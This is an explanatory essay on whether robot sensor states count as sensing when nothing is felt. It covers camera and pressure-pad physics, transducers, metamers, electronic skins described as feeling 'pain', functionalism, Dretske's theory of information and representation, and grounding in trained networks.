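# Robot sensors and sensation: whether states caused by objects count as sensing when nothing is felt

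## What is asked, and how an object puts a robot into a state

Robots carry devices that respond to light, sound, pressure, heat and chemicals, and engineers describe those devices in words that come from the human senses. In their terms, a camera gives a robot vision and a pressure pad gives it touch. In recent years several laboratories have built artificial skins that they say detect pain. Philosophers of mind ask whether these words mean the same thing for a machine as for a person.

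Someone who looks at a cup takes in information about it, and there is also something it is like for that person to see its colour. Philosophers call this felt quality "phenomenal character" or speak of "qualia" (singular "quale"). The entry on qualia in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the examples of stubbing a toe, sipping fresh coffee and seeing the Northern Lights. A robot plainly takes in information of some kind too, but suppose it feels nothing. Is it then sensing the cup, or do people merely say that it is?

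Philosophers have given four main answers. Functionalists define a sensory state by its causes and effects, so they hold that a robot whose states have the right ones senses in the full sense of the word. Some philosophers think that a quality such as red can occur in a system without anyone feeling it. Others grant only that robots do something like sensing. Others think that sensing requires a living body, or at least a skilled one, so a chip mounted on a bracket does not sense. All four groups can accept the same physics, which already rules out a few tempting mistakes.

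### One robot, one cup, three claims

A robot arm on a workbench has a colour camera above its gripper and a pressure pad on one finger. Somebody puts a red cup on the bench. The arm swings over, closes its fingers on the cup and lifts it. An onlooker might make any of three claims about what happened inside the robot.

The causal claim is that the cup changed the robot's internal state. Light from the cup changed the charge on the camera chip, and contact with the cup changed the electrical resistance of the pad. The chip and the pad are transducers, devices that turn a physical quantity such as light or pressure into a signal the system can use. "Impact-response" is a name for a change of state that an outside object causes in this way.

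The use claim is that the robot then used the change, for example to tell the cup from the bench, store the cup's position, or tighten its grip when the pad's signal dropped. An impact-response that the system also uses to discriminate, remember, decide or act is a functional sensory state.

The feeling claim is that the robot experienced something while in the state, such as the cup looking red to it or the rim feeling hard.

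The causal claim can hold without the use claim. A security camera with its cable pulled out undergoes impact-responses all day, but nothing uses them. *Digital People* (Perkowitz, 2004) describes how the two Mars rovers that landed in January 2004 used theirs. Each rover built a three-dimensional map from two video cameras, picked out a landmark such as a tall rock, and used it to work out its own position to within 1 per cent of the distance it had travelled. The rover could not have planned its route without the camera states, so they were functional sensory states.

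Feeling can also occur when no outside object causes it. The usual example is phantom limb pain. Many people who have lost a leg go on having real pain that seems to come from the missing part, although there is no foot for an object to press on. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to help with this pain in *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli*.

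Hardly anyone disputes that objects cause states in a working robot, or that the robot uses those states. People disagree about whether that use comes with feeling, and whether a state without feeling should be called "sensory".

### Healthy people, healthy diets, healthy economies

The second half of that dispute concerns a word, and philosophers have an old example of how a word's use can extend. A doctor who calls a patient healthy uses the word literally, because the patient's body is in the condition the word names. The doctor may also call a diet healthy because it produces health in somebody, or a complexion healthy because it is a sign of health in somebody. Health itself is in the living body, and the word applies to other things through some definite relation to that health. Aristotle used this example, and Thomas Aquinas later made it part of a theory of analogical words.

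A finance minister who talks of a healthy economy is using the word "healthy" more loosely. The economy is growing and most people have work, which is a bit like a body in good order, and the comparison makes the speech more vivid. If the minister replaced the word with the growth figures, the audience would lose no information.

"The robot sees the cup" can be read in the same ways. The sentence is literal if "sees" means what it means when said of a person or an animal. It is analogical if people borrow the word because of a real likeness, but the robot lacks what the word names. A robot and a person are alike in that the same cup acts on both, and both tell its colour from the colour of the bench and steer a hand to it. The diet is an imperfect comparison, since the word is applied to it because of a causal link and would be applied to the robot because of a resemblance. Some talk about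 machines is only metaphor, as when a photographer tells a model that the camera loves her.

The line between analogy and metaphor is not sharp, but a rough test is how much we can predict from the borrowed word. If the robot sees the cup even by analogy, then switching off the lights should disrupt its grasp, and hiding the cup behind a box should give it trouble. We can't predict anything about what a camera will do next from the metaphor "the camera loves her".

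Someone who thinks that "see" means using light to find out about things can hold that the robot literally sees but feels nothing. Only someone who thinks that a felt quality is part of what "see" means has to treat whether the robot sees and whether it feels anything as one question. Psychologists and philosophers have used surveys to study the separate question of what ordinary speakers mean when they say that a robot sees.

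### From light to a colour triplet

The camera chip is a sheet of silicon with millions of tiny light-collecting cells called photosites. When the silicon absorbs a photon (the smallest unit of light), the photon's energy frees an electron, and the photosite holds the electron until the exposure ends. Some photons bounce off or are lost in other ways. The chip's quantum efficiency is the share of photons that free an electron.

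Suppose that 10,000 photons from the side of the red cup reach one photosite during an exposure, and that the efficiency is 60 per cent. The photosite then holds 6,000 electrons. A small capacitor turns this charge into a voltage, in strict proportion, so that twice the electrons give twice the voltage. An analogue-to-digital converter then measures the voltage against a scale of equal steps. A 12-bit converter has 2¹² = 4,096 of them. If the top of the scale corresponds to 12,000 electrons, the cup has filled half of it:

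6,000 / 12,000 × 4,096 = 2,048

The sensor has recorded the side of the cup as the number 2,048. A second exposure would probably give a slightly different number, because photons arrive at random. Around an average of 6,000 electrons, the typical scatter is the square root of 6,000, which is about 77 electrons, or 26 steps on the converter. The same cup in the same light might give 2,031 and then 2,070.

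An electron freed by a red photon is no different from one freed by a green photon, so the charge on a photosite indicates how many photons freed electrons but not their wavelength. To capture colour, manufacturers cover the photosites with a mosaic of tiny filters, usually in blocks of four, with one red, two green and one blue. Each photosite then responds mainly to one part of the spectrum. Software estimates the two missing values at each point from its neighbours, giving three numbers for every picture element, or pixel. For the side of the cup, they might be 2,048 for red, 410 for green and 330 for blue.

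At this stage, "the robot registers red" means that it has recorded that triplet. Perkowitz describes a digital image as a stream of bits for the position and colour of each pixel, and he calls video cameras the "eyes" of the processors behind them. A frame of 1,024 by 768 pixels, a usual size for a monitor when he wrote, holds 786,432 triplets. No single triplet represents a cup, so software still has to find edges, group the pixels that belong together and match the group to something it has stored. Early machines were very slow at this. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the robot Shakey took hours to work out its actions as it scanned its surroundings.

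Good optics alone do not do this for people either. Perkowitz retells a case from the neurologist Oliver Sacks, of a middle-aged man who regained his sight after decades of blindness. Light reached his brain again, and he struggled hard to make sense of it, but he never learned to take in the world by eye. His trouble lay between cause and use. (He was presumably having visual experiences all the while, which makes him nearly the reverse of a robot that handles cups well and feels nothing.)

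### From contact to a number

The simplest pressure pad is a soft material that conducts electricity better when something squeezes it. Qiu and colleagues made theirs from porous graphene, a form of carbon, in silicone rubber. Pressure deforms the pores, which opens more conducting paths and lowers the resistance. Their pad responded within 31 milliseconds of a press, recovered within 43, and withstood 2,000 presses at 4 kilopascals with no notable loss of performance.

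Engineers commonly turn the pad's resistance into a number by putting the pad in series with a fixed resistor and measuring the voltage across that resistor. Say the supply is 3.3 volts, the fixed resistor is 10,000 ohms, and the untouched pad has a resistance of a million ohms. Nearly all of the voltage drops across the pad, leaving about 0.03 volts across the fixed resistor. A 12-bit converter with a 3.3-volt range turns that into 41. When the gripper closes on the cup, the pad's resistance falls to 10,000 ohms, the same as the fixed resistor's, so the voltage splits evenly and the converter puts out 2,048.

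The camera gave the same number, 2,048, for the red of the cup. Whether that number counts as a colour or a pressure depends only on where it came from and what the rest of the robot does with it. A functionalist will accept this, since functionalists hold that causes and effects alone make a state the kind of state it is. Someone who thinks that red has a character of its own, apart from causes and effects, will want to know where in the robot that character could be.

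Another kind of touch sensor uses a camera instead of pressure-sensitive material. The robot's fingertip is a pad of clear, soft gel with a thin reflective coating on the outside and a small camera and some lamps behind it. The rim of the cup dents the gel. The lamps shine from different sides, often in different colours, so a slope that faces a red lamp reflects more red light to the camera. Software works out the slope at each point from the colour and adds the slopes up into a relief map of the contact. GelSight, from Edward Adelson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known design.

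A robot with such a fingertip could trace the rim of the cup in a dark room, and an onlooker would say that it was touching the cup rather than looking at it. But all its signals would begin as light striking silicon. So the type of transducer does not settle which sense a robot is using, if it is using one.

### What makes something a transducer

Engineers use the word "transducer" broadly. Principia Cybernetica Web's *TRANSDUCTION*, an entry that goes back to the communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff, defines transduction as the conversion of one type of signal into another, without memory. A loudspeaker turns electrical oscillations into sound waves, and the human eye turns patterns of light into nerve impulses.

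The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn needed something narrower. His paper *Computation and cognition* (1980, online since 2010) starts from the idea that people and computers are both physical systems whose behaviour follows rules for handling symbols. On this view, physical events must be converted into symbols somewhere. His 1984 book, also called *Computation and Cognition*, assigns that conversion to the transducer and sets conditions on it. A transducer works in one primitive step, without handling symbols on the way. The stimulus drives it, largely regardless of what the rest of the system believes or wants. A correct description of it is a function from physical events to symbols. The input is described only in the vocabulary of physics, the output is something a computation can use, and physical law explains how one leads to the other.

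On Pylyshyn's account, the camera chip with its converter is a transducer. It takes in photons and outputs the number 2,048, and semiconductor physics explains every step between. The robot's cup-recognition program is not a transducer, however reliable it is, because cups can be steel or paper, squat or tall, and "cup" is not a term in any physical law. So on this account, a robot or a person can have transducers for light and pressure, but not for cups.

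Pylyshyn's condition about independence is harder to keep. In many cameras the software lengthens the exposure when the picture comes out dark, and 2,048 then stands for fewer photons per second. Bodies make similar adjustments. Wang, Guadarrama Olvera and Cheng (2025), who work on robot skin at the Technical University of Munich, review the physiology of the reflex that pulls a hand back from something harmful. They note that no fixed temperature triggers it in people. It depends on how excitable the pathway in the spinal cord is, on signals from the brain, and on how the stimulus changes over time. If the brain can turn a detector up or down, the stimulus alone does not determine the detector's output. One can reply that the brain adjusts the detector's gain and leaves its basic operation alone, like someone turning a volume knob. That saves the definition but makes the border between sensing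 and thinking less sharp than Pylyshyn wanted.

A transducer turns light from a cup into a number, but no definition of this kind can explain how that number comes to be about the cup.

### Same state, different causes

The number by itself can hardly be about the cup, because many other things would produce the same number. A photosite ends up with 6,000 electrons whether it converts 10,000 photons at 60 per cent or 15,000 at 40 per cent. Filters reduce this ambiguity but don't remove it.

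This example uses round figures, though real filters have messier curves. Suppose the photosite under the red filter converts 50 per cent of red photons, 40 per cent of yellow and 10 per cent of green. The one under the green filter converts 10 per cent of red, 40 per cent of yellow and 50 per cent of green, and the one under the blue filter responds to none of the three. Suppose also that two lights shine on the chip.

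| Light reaching each photosite | Electrons, red filter | Electrons, green filter | Electrons, blue filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 yellow photons | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 |
| 6,000 red and 6,000 green photons | 3,000 + 600 = 3,600 | 600 + 3,000 = 3,600 | 0 |

The converter turns both lights into the same triplet, (1,229, 1,229, 0). Although one light contains only yellow and the other contains none, they put the robot into the same state, apart from random scatter. Lights with different spectra that yield the same triplet are called metamers.

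Many different lights produce the same three numbers in a camera. If the visible spectrum is sampled every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, a light takes 31 numbers to describe, and the camera reduces these to three. That leaves 28 linearly independent ways to change the light without changing the triplet, provided no wavelength ends up with fewer than zero photons. Human eyes have the same limitation because daylight colour vision relies on three types of cone cell. Colour screens depend on this to make people see yellow by mixing three kinds of light. Since the cones and the camera's filters have different response curves, two lights that match for a person may differ for the robot, and vice versa.

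Many different lights produce the same triplet, and a single cup produces many triplets as afternoon turns into evening. So even an observer who knew every detail of the robot's camera state could not tell from it that a red cup was there. A good photograph of the cup, shown on a tablet at the right distance, might produce the same state.

This bears on an older dispute about human perception. The psychologist James Gibson held that people pick up the layout of their surroundings directly from the structure of the light, without inference. Fodor and Pylyshyn dispute this in *How direct is visual perception?* (1981). They argue that transducers respond to properties of light, and that getting from the light to the things that reflected it takes inference. They also think a conciliatory reading of Gibson would keep much that was true and important in his work, but that he would have rejected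 it.

Whoever is right about people, the robot on the workbench needs a way to tell the members of the triplet apart. It can compare views from several angles. It can also reach out, and if its pad meets flat glass where there should have been a curved side, it has found the picture on the tablet, not the cup. In both cases the robot is using its states, so any connection between a state and the cup in particular, rather than whatever sends out that light, depends a good deal on how the robot uses the state. This doesn't separate robots from people, since a person can also be wrong about what caused a sensory state, and nobody concludes that the person was not sensing.

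### Electronic skins and the word "pain"

The borrowed vocabulary has lately gone furthest in descriptions of touch. An electronic skin is a flexible sheet of sensors that covers part of a robot. The more ambitious ones are "neuromorphic", meaning that their circuits imitate how nerve cells signal. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) announces one such skin, which the team presented in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as having "active pain and injury perception". The university also says that the skin sets a new standard for "empathetic" robotics.

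One can describe the device without any of those words. According to the technology site TechSpot, pressure sensors sit in a stretchable polymer sheet, and a circuit turns their readings into trains of electrical pulses. A thesis on the same skin, *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, puts its resolution at 10 millinewtons, roughly the weight of a paper clip. When pressure passes a preset level, a local circuit moves the arm away without waiting for the central processor. Each sensor also sends a pulse at regular intervals when nothing is touching it. If the pulse stops, the system treats that spot as damaged, and someone can replace the module.

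Qiu and colleagues put two kinds of sensor on a robot hand. One is a film that produces a voltage as soon as it is pressed, and the voltage follows the pressure from moment to moment. The other is the graphene pad, wired to a transistor with a short memory. The transistor's electrodes and channel lie on a layer of chitosan, in which protons can move. Each press drives protons towards the channel, which increases the current flowing through it. When the press ends, the protons drift back. If a new press comes before they have finished, the current starts from a higher level and climbs further. With paired voltage pulses 39 milliseconds apart, the second current peak was 57 per cent higher than the first. With pulses 1.115 seconds apart, it was 4.3 per cent higher.

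In bench tests, the team set the sensor's pain threshold at a transistor current of 3.5 microamperes, and a pressure of 12.80 kilopascals was enough to pass it. The robot hand also had a preset pain threshold, and whether a press crossed it depended on how hard and how long the press was. A press of 10 kilopascals for 0.21 seconds stayed below the threshold and counted as harmless. The same pressure for 0.49 seconds crossed it because the effect had time to build up, and the hand flipped out of the way. The system then lowered its threshold, and a press of 0.06 seconds was enough to cross it.

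| What happened in the device | What its makers call it | Whose device |
|---|---|---|
| A transistor current rose above 3.5 microamperes | The emergence of pain | Qiu and colleagues |
| A light press gave a larger current than usual when it came 1.4 seconds after a hard one | Pain sensitization after injury | Qiu and colleagues |
| The same light press gave the usual current when it came after 4 seconds | Desensitization | Qiu and colleagues |
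| Intense or persistent pressure set off a local movement | Active pain detection | City University of Hong Kong |

The left-hand column records what the instruments and moving parts did, and there is no reason to doubt it. The middle column adds a comparison with animals, which is partly good. Injured skin does become more sensitive for a while, and a spinal reflex does act before the brain is involved. But Qiu and colleagues chose the figure of 3.5 microamperes because at that level the current began to fade slowly after a press instead of dropping at once. That reflects how protons behave in a film, not anything to do with pain. The pressure of 10 kilopascals is about what a one-kilogram bag of sugar exerts through ten square centimetres, and half a second of it on a person's palm would be unremarkable.

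Such devices imitate what physiologists call nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli. Pain is the experience that often goes with it. *A Bioinspired Artificial Injury Response System Based on a Robust Polymer Memristor*, a paper on another artificial skin, quotes a definition of pain in its introduction as a "complex constellation of unpleasant sensory, emotional and cognitive experiences". By that definition, a threshold current is pain only if an experience comes with it, and nothing on a robot hand measures experience.

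The robot hand would not clearly qualify as being in pain even if pain were defined by its causes and effects, without reference to experience. In a sample definition of this type from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, pain is a state that results from bodily injury, produces the belief that something is wrong, a desire for relief, and unhappiness and anxiety, and leads to groans and movement away from the cause. The robot hand moves away, but apart from a lowered threshold, it has nothing corresponding to the belief, desire or distress. A functionalist can therefore deny that this hand is in pain and still hold that some other robot might be.

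The people who build these skins often know that they are borrowing the word "pain". The title of a University of Glasgow press release, *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots*, states that the skin feels pain, but in the text a researcher explains that no pain "as we know it" was involved and that the word is "simply a shorthand way" to describe learning from an outside stimulus. BGR's *Can Robots Feel Pain?*, a news article on the Hong Kong skin, answers yes in its headline. Its second sentence concedes that robots cannot actually feel pain, but then credits the robot with being "aware of what pain would feel like", which would take more of a mind than feeling pain does.

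The term "pain signal" is better justified in one part of the work by Qiu and colleagues. They also fitted their sensors inside the sockets of artificial legs, where the stump was likely to bear too much weight, and tested them with people who had lost a leg below the knee. The participants rated their own discomfort on a numerical scale, an experimenter rated it from their faces, and the team compared both ratings with the device's output. Here the signal is called a "pain signal" much as a complexion is called healthy, because it is a sign of something in a person. The person can confirm or deny that the sign was right, whereas there is no such report to check the same current against when it comes from the robot hand.

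## The view that a sensory state is defined by its function

The red cup affects the workbench as well as the robot. Its weight bends the wood slightly, and if it holds hot tea, it warms the spot where it stands. Nobody thinks the bench senses the cup, so anyone who claims that the robot arm literally senses it has to name something the arm does with the cup's effects that the bench doesn't. Functionalists think they can do this by pointing to the causes and effects of the arm's states.

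### Air, iron and thermostats

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle holds that a sense takes on the form of a thing without its matter, as wax takes the imprint of a signet ring without the gold. But things without senses also change when something acts on them. Plants, for example, grow warm and cold, and he does not think that they perceive. At the end of Book II, chapter 12, he asks what smelling is besides being affected by an odour, since an odour also affects the air, and the air can't smell anything. He answers that smelling is perceiving, while the air only becomes perceptible.

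Scholars disagree about what Aristotle thought happens in the body during perception. Richard Sorabji reads him as saying that the organ literally takes on the quality, so that the jelly in the eye turns red when someone looks at a red cup. Myles Burnyeat thinks Aristotle meant no such bodily change, and that taking on the form of red simply is becoming aware of red. The dispute depends partly on whether the word "also" belongs in the Greek of that line. Burnyeat concluded that functionalists cannot claim Aristotle as a forerunner, because Aristotle took living matter to be capable of awareness from the start, unlike the matter of modern physics.

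A modern version of the puzzle uses a bar of iron, which rusts in the presence of water and not otherwise. The American philosopher Robert Brandom calls this a "reliable differential responsive disposition", a dependable tendency to respond to some things and not to others. A person who says "red" when a red thing comes into view has one too. For Brandom, the person differs from the iron because the person's response is connected to other claims. Somebody who calls a cup red has to accept that it is coloured and not green. In *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*, deVries (2011) defends Wilfrid Sellars's idea that perception also needs sense impressions, and criticises Brandom for leaving out the sensory side of perception. Iron has the disposition without any sentience, and deVries does not think that turning the response into a belief adds any.

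In an older thermostat, two bonded strips of metal shrink at different rates as the room cools, so the pair bends, closes a switch and starts the boiler. The pair is a transducer, and its bending is an impact-response that the device uses to act. Its bent state therefore fits the definition of a functional sensory state, but few people would say that a thermostat senses the cold as they do. A functionalist can either accept that it senses in a very minimal way or require that a sensory state be used for more than operating one switch.

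Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, considers the deflationary view that seeing is only sensitivity to light. He asks why people say only as a metaphor that light-sensitive plants see, and suggests that perhaps people are also merely sensitive to light. He doesn't settle for this view because he is sure that he has felt qualities to explain.

### Putnam, Armstrong and Lewis on roles

Hilary Putnam's paper "Minds and Machines" (1960) compared mental states with the states of a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose whole behaviour follows from a table of rules. A much simplified table for the robot's gripper needs two rows. A pad reading of 1,000 can serve as the line between an empty hand and a firm grip.

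| Present state | Pad below 1,000 | Pad at 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| A | Close the fingers a little; stay in A | Stop closing; go to B |
| B | Close the fingers a little; go to A | Lift; stay in B |

The table fully specifies B as a state of this machine. B could be a voltage in a chip or the position of a lever in a wooden box. Rapaport gives a parallel example from a teaching language for a software robot named Karel. Karel has a basic command to turn left but none to turn right, so programmers define "turn right" as three left turns. They could use seven instead, and every program that tells Karel to turn right would still work.

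In a 1967 paper now known as "The Nature of Mental States", Putnam argued that pain is a state defined by its function. The rival theory was that pain is a particular state of the brain. That theory requires an octopus in pain and a person in pain to share a physical and chemical brain state, even though their brains are very different. It is much easier to believe that the octopus and the person have states that play the same role.

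Brown, in *Functionalism and Sensations*, credits Ned Block and Jerry Fodor with refuting the machine-table version of functionalism. One of its faults is that a machine of this kind is in only one state at a time, whereas a person can smell coffee and hear a bell at once. Functionalists gave up the table but kept the idea that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role.

David Armstrong applied that idea to perception in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). He argued that to perceive is to acquire beliefs, true or false, about one's surroundings and one's own body through the senses. He tied such beliefs to the ability to act selectively. A dog that has seen which of two bowls holds the food can go to that bowl. The robot arm does well by this standard. After looking at the bench, it has a position for the cup, which it can use to grasp the cup or steer round it. What the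 robot stores can also be false, unlike anything in the bench or the iron bar, for example if the "cup" is a photograph on a tablet.

The obvious difficulty is that people can see things without believing them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Armstrong replied that such a person is still inclined to believe that the lines differ, but that better knowledge holds this inclination in check. His reply works fairly well for illusions, but less well when someone sees far more than they form beliefs about. Dretske later built much of his theory on such cases.

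In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), David Lewis imagined a Martian with a hydraulic mind. When someone pinches its skin, small cavities in its feet inflate, and the inflation does everything that pain does in people. He also imagined a madman who has the same brain state as other people in pain, but in him it is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach and makes him think about mathematics. Lewis wanted to say that both are in pain. He proposed that pain, for a given population, is the state that typically plays the role of pain in that population. The Martian is in pain because the inflation plays that role among Martians, and the madman is in pain because his brain state plays it among human beings.

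Lewis's solution would also cover faulty robots. One arm might leave the factory with crossed wires, so that contact makes it open its fingers. The state of its pad can still be a touch state, because the same state guides the grip in the other arms of that model.

In another paper of 1980, "Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision", Lewis asked what makes an experience a case of seeing. His answer, roughly, was that the scene before the eyes has to cause a matching experience, and that a different scene would have caused a correspondingly different one. An artificial eye that preserved this dependence would let its wearer see, however little it resembled a natural eye, so having a camera does not rule out sight. But Lewis's wearer already has visual experiences, whereas a robot has them only if a state with the right role is a visual experience. Lewis had no doubt about the equivalent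 claim for pain, that the state with the role of pain is the feeling itself.

Philosophers disagree about whether a state could play the whole functional role without feeling like anything. Brown thinks that functionalists have not ruled this out, and offers them a more modest definition. A sensation of blue would be a state that has some qualitative character, has its place in a quality space (an ordering of sensations by likeness and difference) and reliably signals blue things. A robot could meet the last two conditions. Brown admits that the definition leaves the disputed condition, "has qualitative character", undefined.

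### What a noisy pad can carry

Fred Dretske started from information, which *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) treats as something that exists whether or not anyone reads it. Tracks in the snow, for example, carry information about the animals in a wood because they depend on the animals in some lawful way. A coincidence carries no information, however long it lasts, so the thermometer in Dretske's room carries the information that his room is at 72 degrees Fahrenheit, but none about a reader's room that happens to be equally warm.

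He gives an exact condition, in which r is a signal, s is some object and F is a property. The signal r carries the information that s is F only if

probability (s is F, given r) = 1

and the probability would have been less than 1 without the signal. (Both probabilities take account of whatever the receiver already knows.) The needle of a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if, given where the needle stands, it is certain that there is some.

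Suppose that the robot's pressure pad touches something half the time and that it makes an error 5 per cent of the time either way. Out of 1,000 moments, 500 are moments of contact, and the pad signals contact in 475 of them. In the other 500 nothing touches the pad, and it signals contact in 25. So of the 500 signals, 475 are right:

probability (contact, given the signal) = 475 / 500 = 0.95

Engineers would measure the pad with the mathematics of communication, which counts information in bits. Before the pad gives its signal, contact and no contact are equally likely, and the uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. Afterwards there remains a 5 per cent chance of error, and the uncertainty left over is

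0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286 bits

The pad therefore transmits 1 − 0.286 ≈ 0.71 bits each time, which an engineer would consider serviceable for a sensor. But on Dretske's account, a signal carries the information that something is touching the pad only if the probability of contact given that signal is 1. Here it is 0.95, so the pad's signal never carries that information.

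Dretske has reasons for a requirement that looks too strict. One is that if the pad's signal carries the information that there is contact, and the main processor gets a good copy of the signal, the copy should carry that information too. Suppose a probability of 0.95 were enough, and the pad and its link to the processor each made errors 5 per cent of the time. Each step meets that standard, but the processor's copy is right about contact only when both steps are right or both are wrong. The probability of that is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, which falls below the standard, so the information is lost even though neither step alone loses it. Similarly, if the pads on two fingers are each right with a probability of 0.95 and their errors are independent, the probability that both fingers are touching something is only about 0.90.

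He also thinks that any figure below 1 would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, so it seems wrong to say that they have the information that it is. The pad also supports this view, because its figure of 0.95 depends on how often the hand touches things. If contact occurs at only 100 moments in 10,000, the pad correctly signals 95 of them and gives 495 false alarms, so only 16 per cent of its signals occur during contact. A pad that never gave a false alarm would score 1 at either rate of contact.

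No real pad is free of false alarms, and neither is the eye. Dretske replies that every measurement takes some things as fixed. For example, the spring in a voltmeter could go slack, but engineers ignore that possibility when they work out what the meter transmits. He calls these fixed things the channel conditions, and concedes that choosing them is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. If all of the pad's errors came from a loose cable, a sound cable could count as a channel condition and the pad would pass, but it fails if the errors are the ordinary noise of a working pad.

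Dretske says that nobody can know by sight that Jimmy has come home if the person they see might well be his twin brother. The same reasoning applies to the robot's camera. In a workshop without pictures of cups, the camera's state may carry the information that there is a cup on the bench. If people start leaving tablets there that show photographs of cups, the same state no longer carries that information, although nothing inside the robot has changed.

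### How a state can be wrong

Information in this sense is always true. Dretske writes that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But people see things that aren't there, and a theory of sensing has to allow for that. In a 1988 passage quoted in Egan's *How to Think About Mental Content*, Dretske says that only a system with "the capacity to get things wrong" has anything approximating meaning when it gets them right.

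He uses the idea of a function to explain how a representation can be wrong. Blue ink on a map means that there is water at that spot because its function is to carry that information. If the map-maker puts the ink in the wrong place, it still means water, and the map is wrong. Something similar happens when a child learns what a bird is. Adults show the child birds and other things, and correct mistakes, until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", that structure has become active without the information it developed to carry, and the child has a false belief.

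According to *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, philosophers who explain meaning in this way usually take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, by natural selection or a similar process. This gives a good answer to Aristotle's question. Odour changes the air and water changes the iron, but neither change has the function of indicating anything, so neither can be wrong. Even if iron rusted without water, the rust would not be a false indication of water.

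This view also allows a noisy pad to represent contact. If the pad's function is to indicate contact, a false alarm misrepresents contact, but a 5 per cent error rate does not stop the pad from representing it. Even a much higher error rate need not. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that prey animals may often register a predator where there is none, because a false alarm does them much less harm than a missed attack.

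The account so far implies that a fuel gauge represents the fuel level, but nobody supposes that fuel gauges have sensations. Dretske adds that a sensory experience is a representation that serves a conceptual system. Suppose someone glances round a well-lit room and sees all 28 people in it, but doesn't count them and forms no belief that there are 28. The experience contained that information, but the person never extracted it. Dretske compares this to the way a photograph holds information. Forming a concept means extracting one piece of information and discarding the rest. The belief "that is an apple" includes nothing about the apple's colour, its size or the orange beside it.

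Dretske distinguishes seeing a thing, which takes a rich sensory state, from recognising what it is, so a two-year-old can see a daisy as well as a botanist can. For a machine to recognise the letter A, he says, its program has to discard the letter's size, slant and colour and end in the same state for every A. A computer that only passed on what it received would be "merely a sophisticated transducer".

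Each camera frame holds far more information than the robot needs, and the recognition program discards nearly all of it to produce the label "cup". This is quite close to Dretske's pattern. The thermostat doesn't fit the pattern because its bent strip holds nothing to extract. The functionalist can therefore explain why the arm is a candidate for sensing and the thermostat isn't, provided that a label that guides grasping and lifting counts as a concept. That is debatable for an arm that can do only two or three things with cups.

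In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske extended the account to felt quality. He argued that how red looks is a matter of which property the experience represents the cup as having. If the arm's states met all his requirements, the cup would look red to the arm. Other philosophers who explain representation by function treat feeling as a separate question. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, holds that consciousness is not what makes conscious states represent, and that nonconscious states can represent in the fullest sense. On that view, the arm could literally represent the cup as red while feeling nothing.

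### Borrowed functions

The pad's job is to indicate contact because an engineer bought it for that purpose. A shopkeeper could mount the same pad under a tray and use it to weigh sugar. A reading of 2,048 would be a mistake about contact if the hand were empty and a mistake about weight if the tray were empty, though nothing inside the device would differ. So what the state represents seems to depend on the owner's plans.

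In 1983 Dretske wrote that thermometers and radios already show traces of what marks the mental, and that people differ from them in how they process and use information. In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), an address to the American Philosophical Association, he argued that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential. They manipulate symbols, but the symbols have meaning only for the people who use the machine, so strictly speaking a calculator does not even add. *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* quotes him as saying that if machines really can add, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached". *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (Dretske 1986) likewise holds that symbols count as information only if they matter to whatever is manipulating them. By that standard, the robot's 2,048 is information for the engineer but not for the arm.

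This doubt applies only to some functionalists, because "function" has two senses. For Putnam and Lewis, a state's function consists of the causes and effects it actually has, and the pad's effects on the grip don't depend on anyone assigning them. For Dretske, a state's function is its purpose, which an engineer can certainly supply. A functionalist could therefore avoid the problem by dropping purposes, but would then need another account of error. Lewis's appeal to what is typical in a population provides one of sorts, which works well for a single faulty arm but badly when a whole production run has the same fault.

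### Functions acquired by training

Dretske's own examples suggest another solution. The structure in the child's head acquired its function through learning, not from an engineer. Many robots now learn too. Engineers set up a neural network, and training adjusts millions or billions of connection strengths until the network does well, so nobody specifies the states between camera and motor by hand.

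Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the internal states of such networks can be about anything in the world. These states are vectors, lists of numbers like the camera's colour triplet but much longer. In the published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they set two conditions. The state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to a thing, and a history of selection, which can include learning, must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions, because people who deal with the world write the text the models learn from, and later training rewards true answers.

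On their account, giving a model a camera or a body doesn't guarantee that its states are connected to objects. In the 2023 version, they discuss CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and find no function in it beyond the matching. They also discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot does fetch things, but its successes and failures never change the language model, so its body gives the model's states no new connection to apples.

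Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept, almost without reservation, that an agent trained by Felix Hill and colleagues in 2020 had states that referred to objects in its virtual world. The agent moved about a simulated three-dimensional room, looked at unfamiliar objects and received a sentence with each one's name, such as "This is a dax". The experimenters then shuffled everything, told the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it only if it did. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach their conclusion because the agent's states for these objects persisted as a result of leading it to the right ones.

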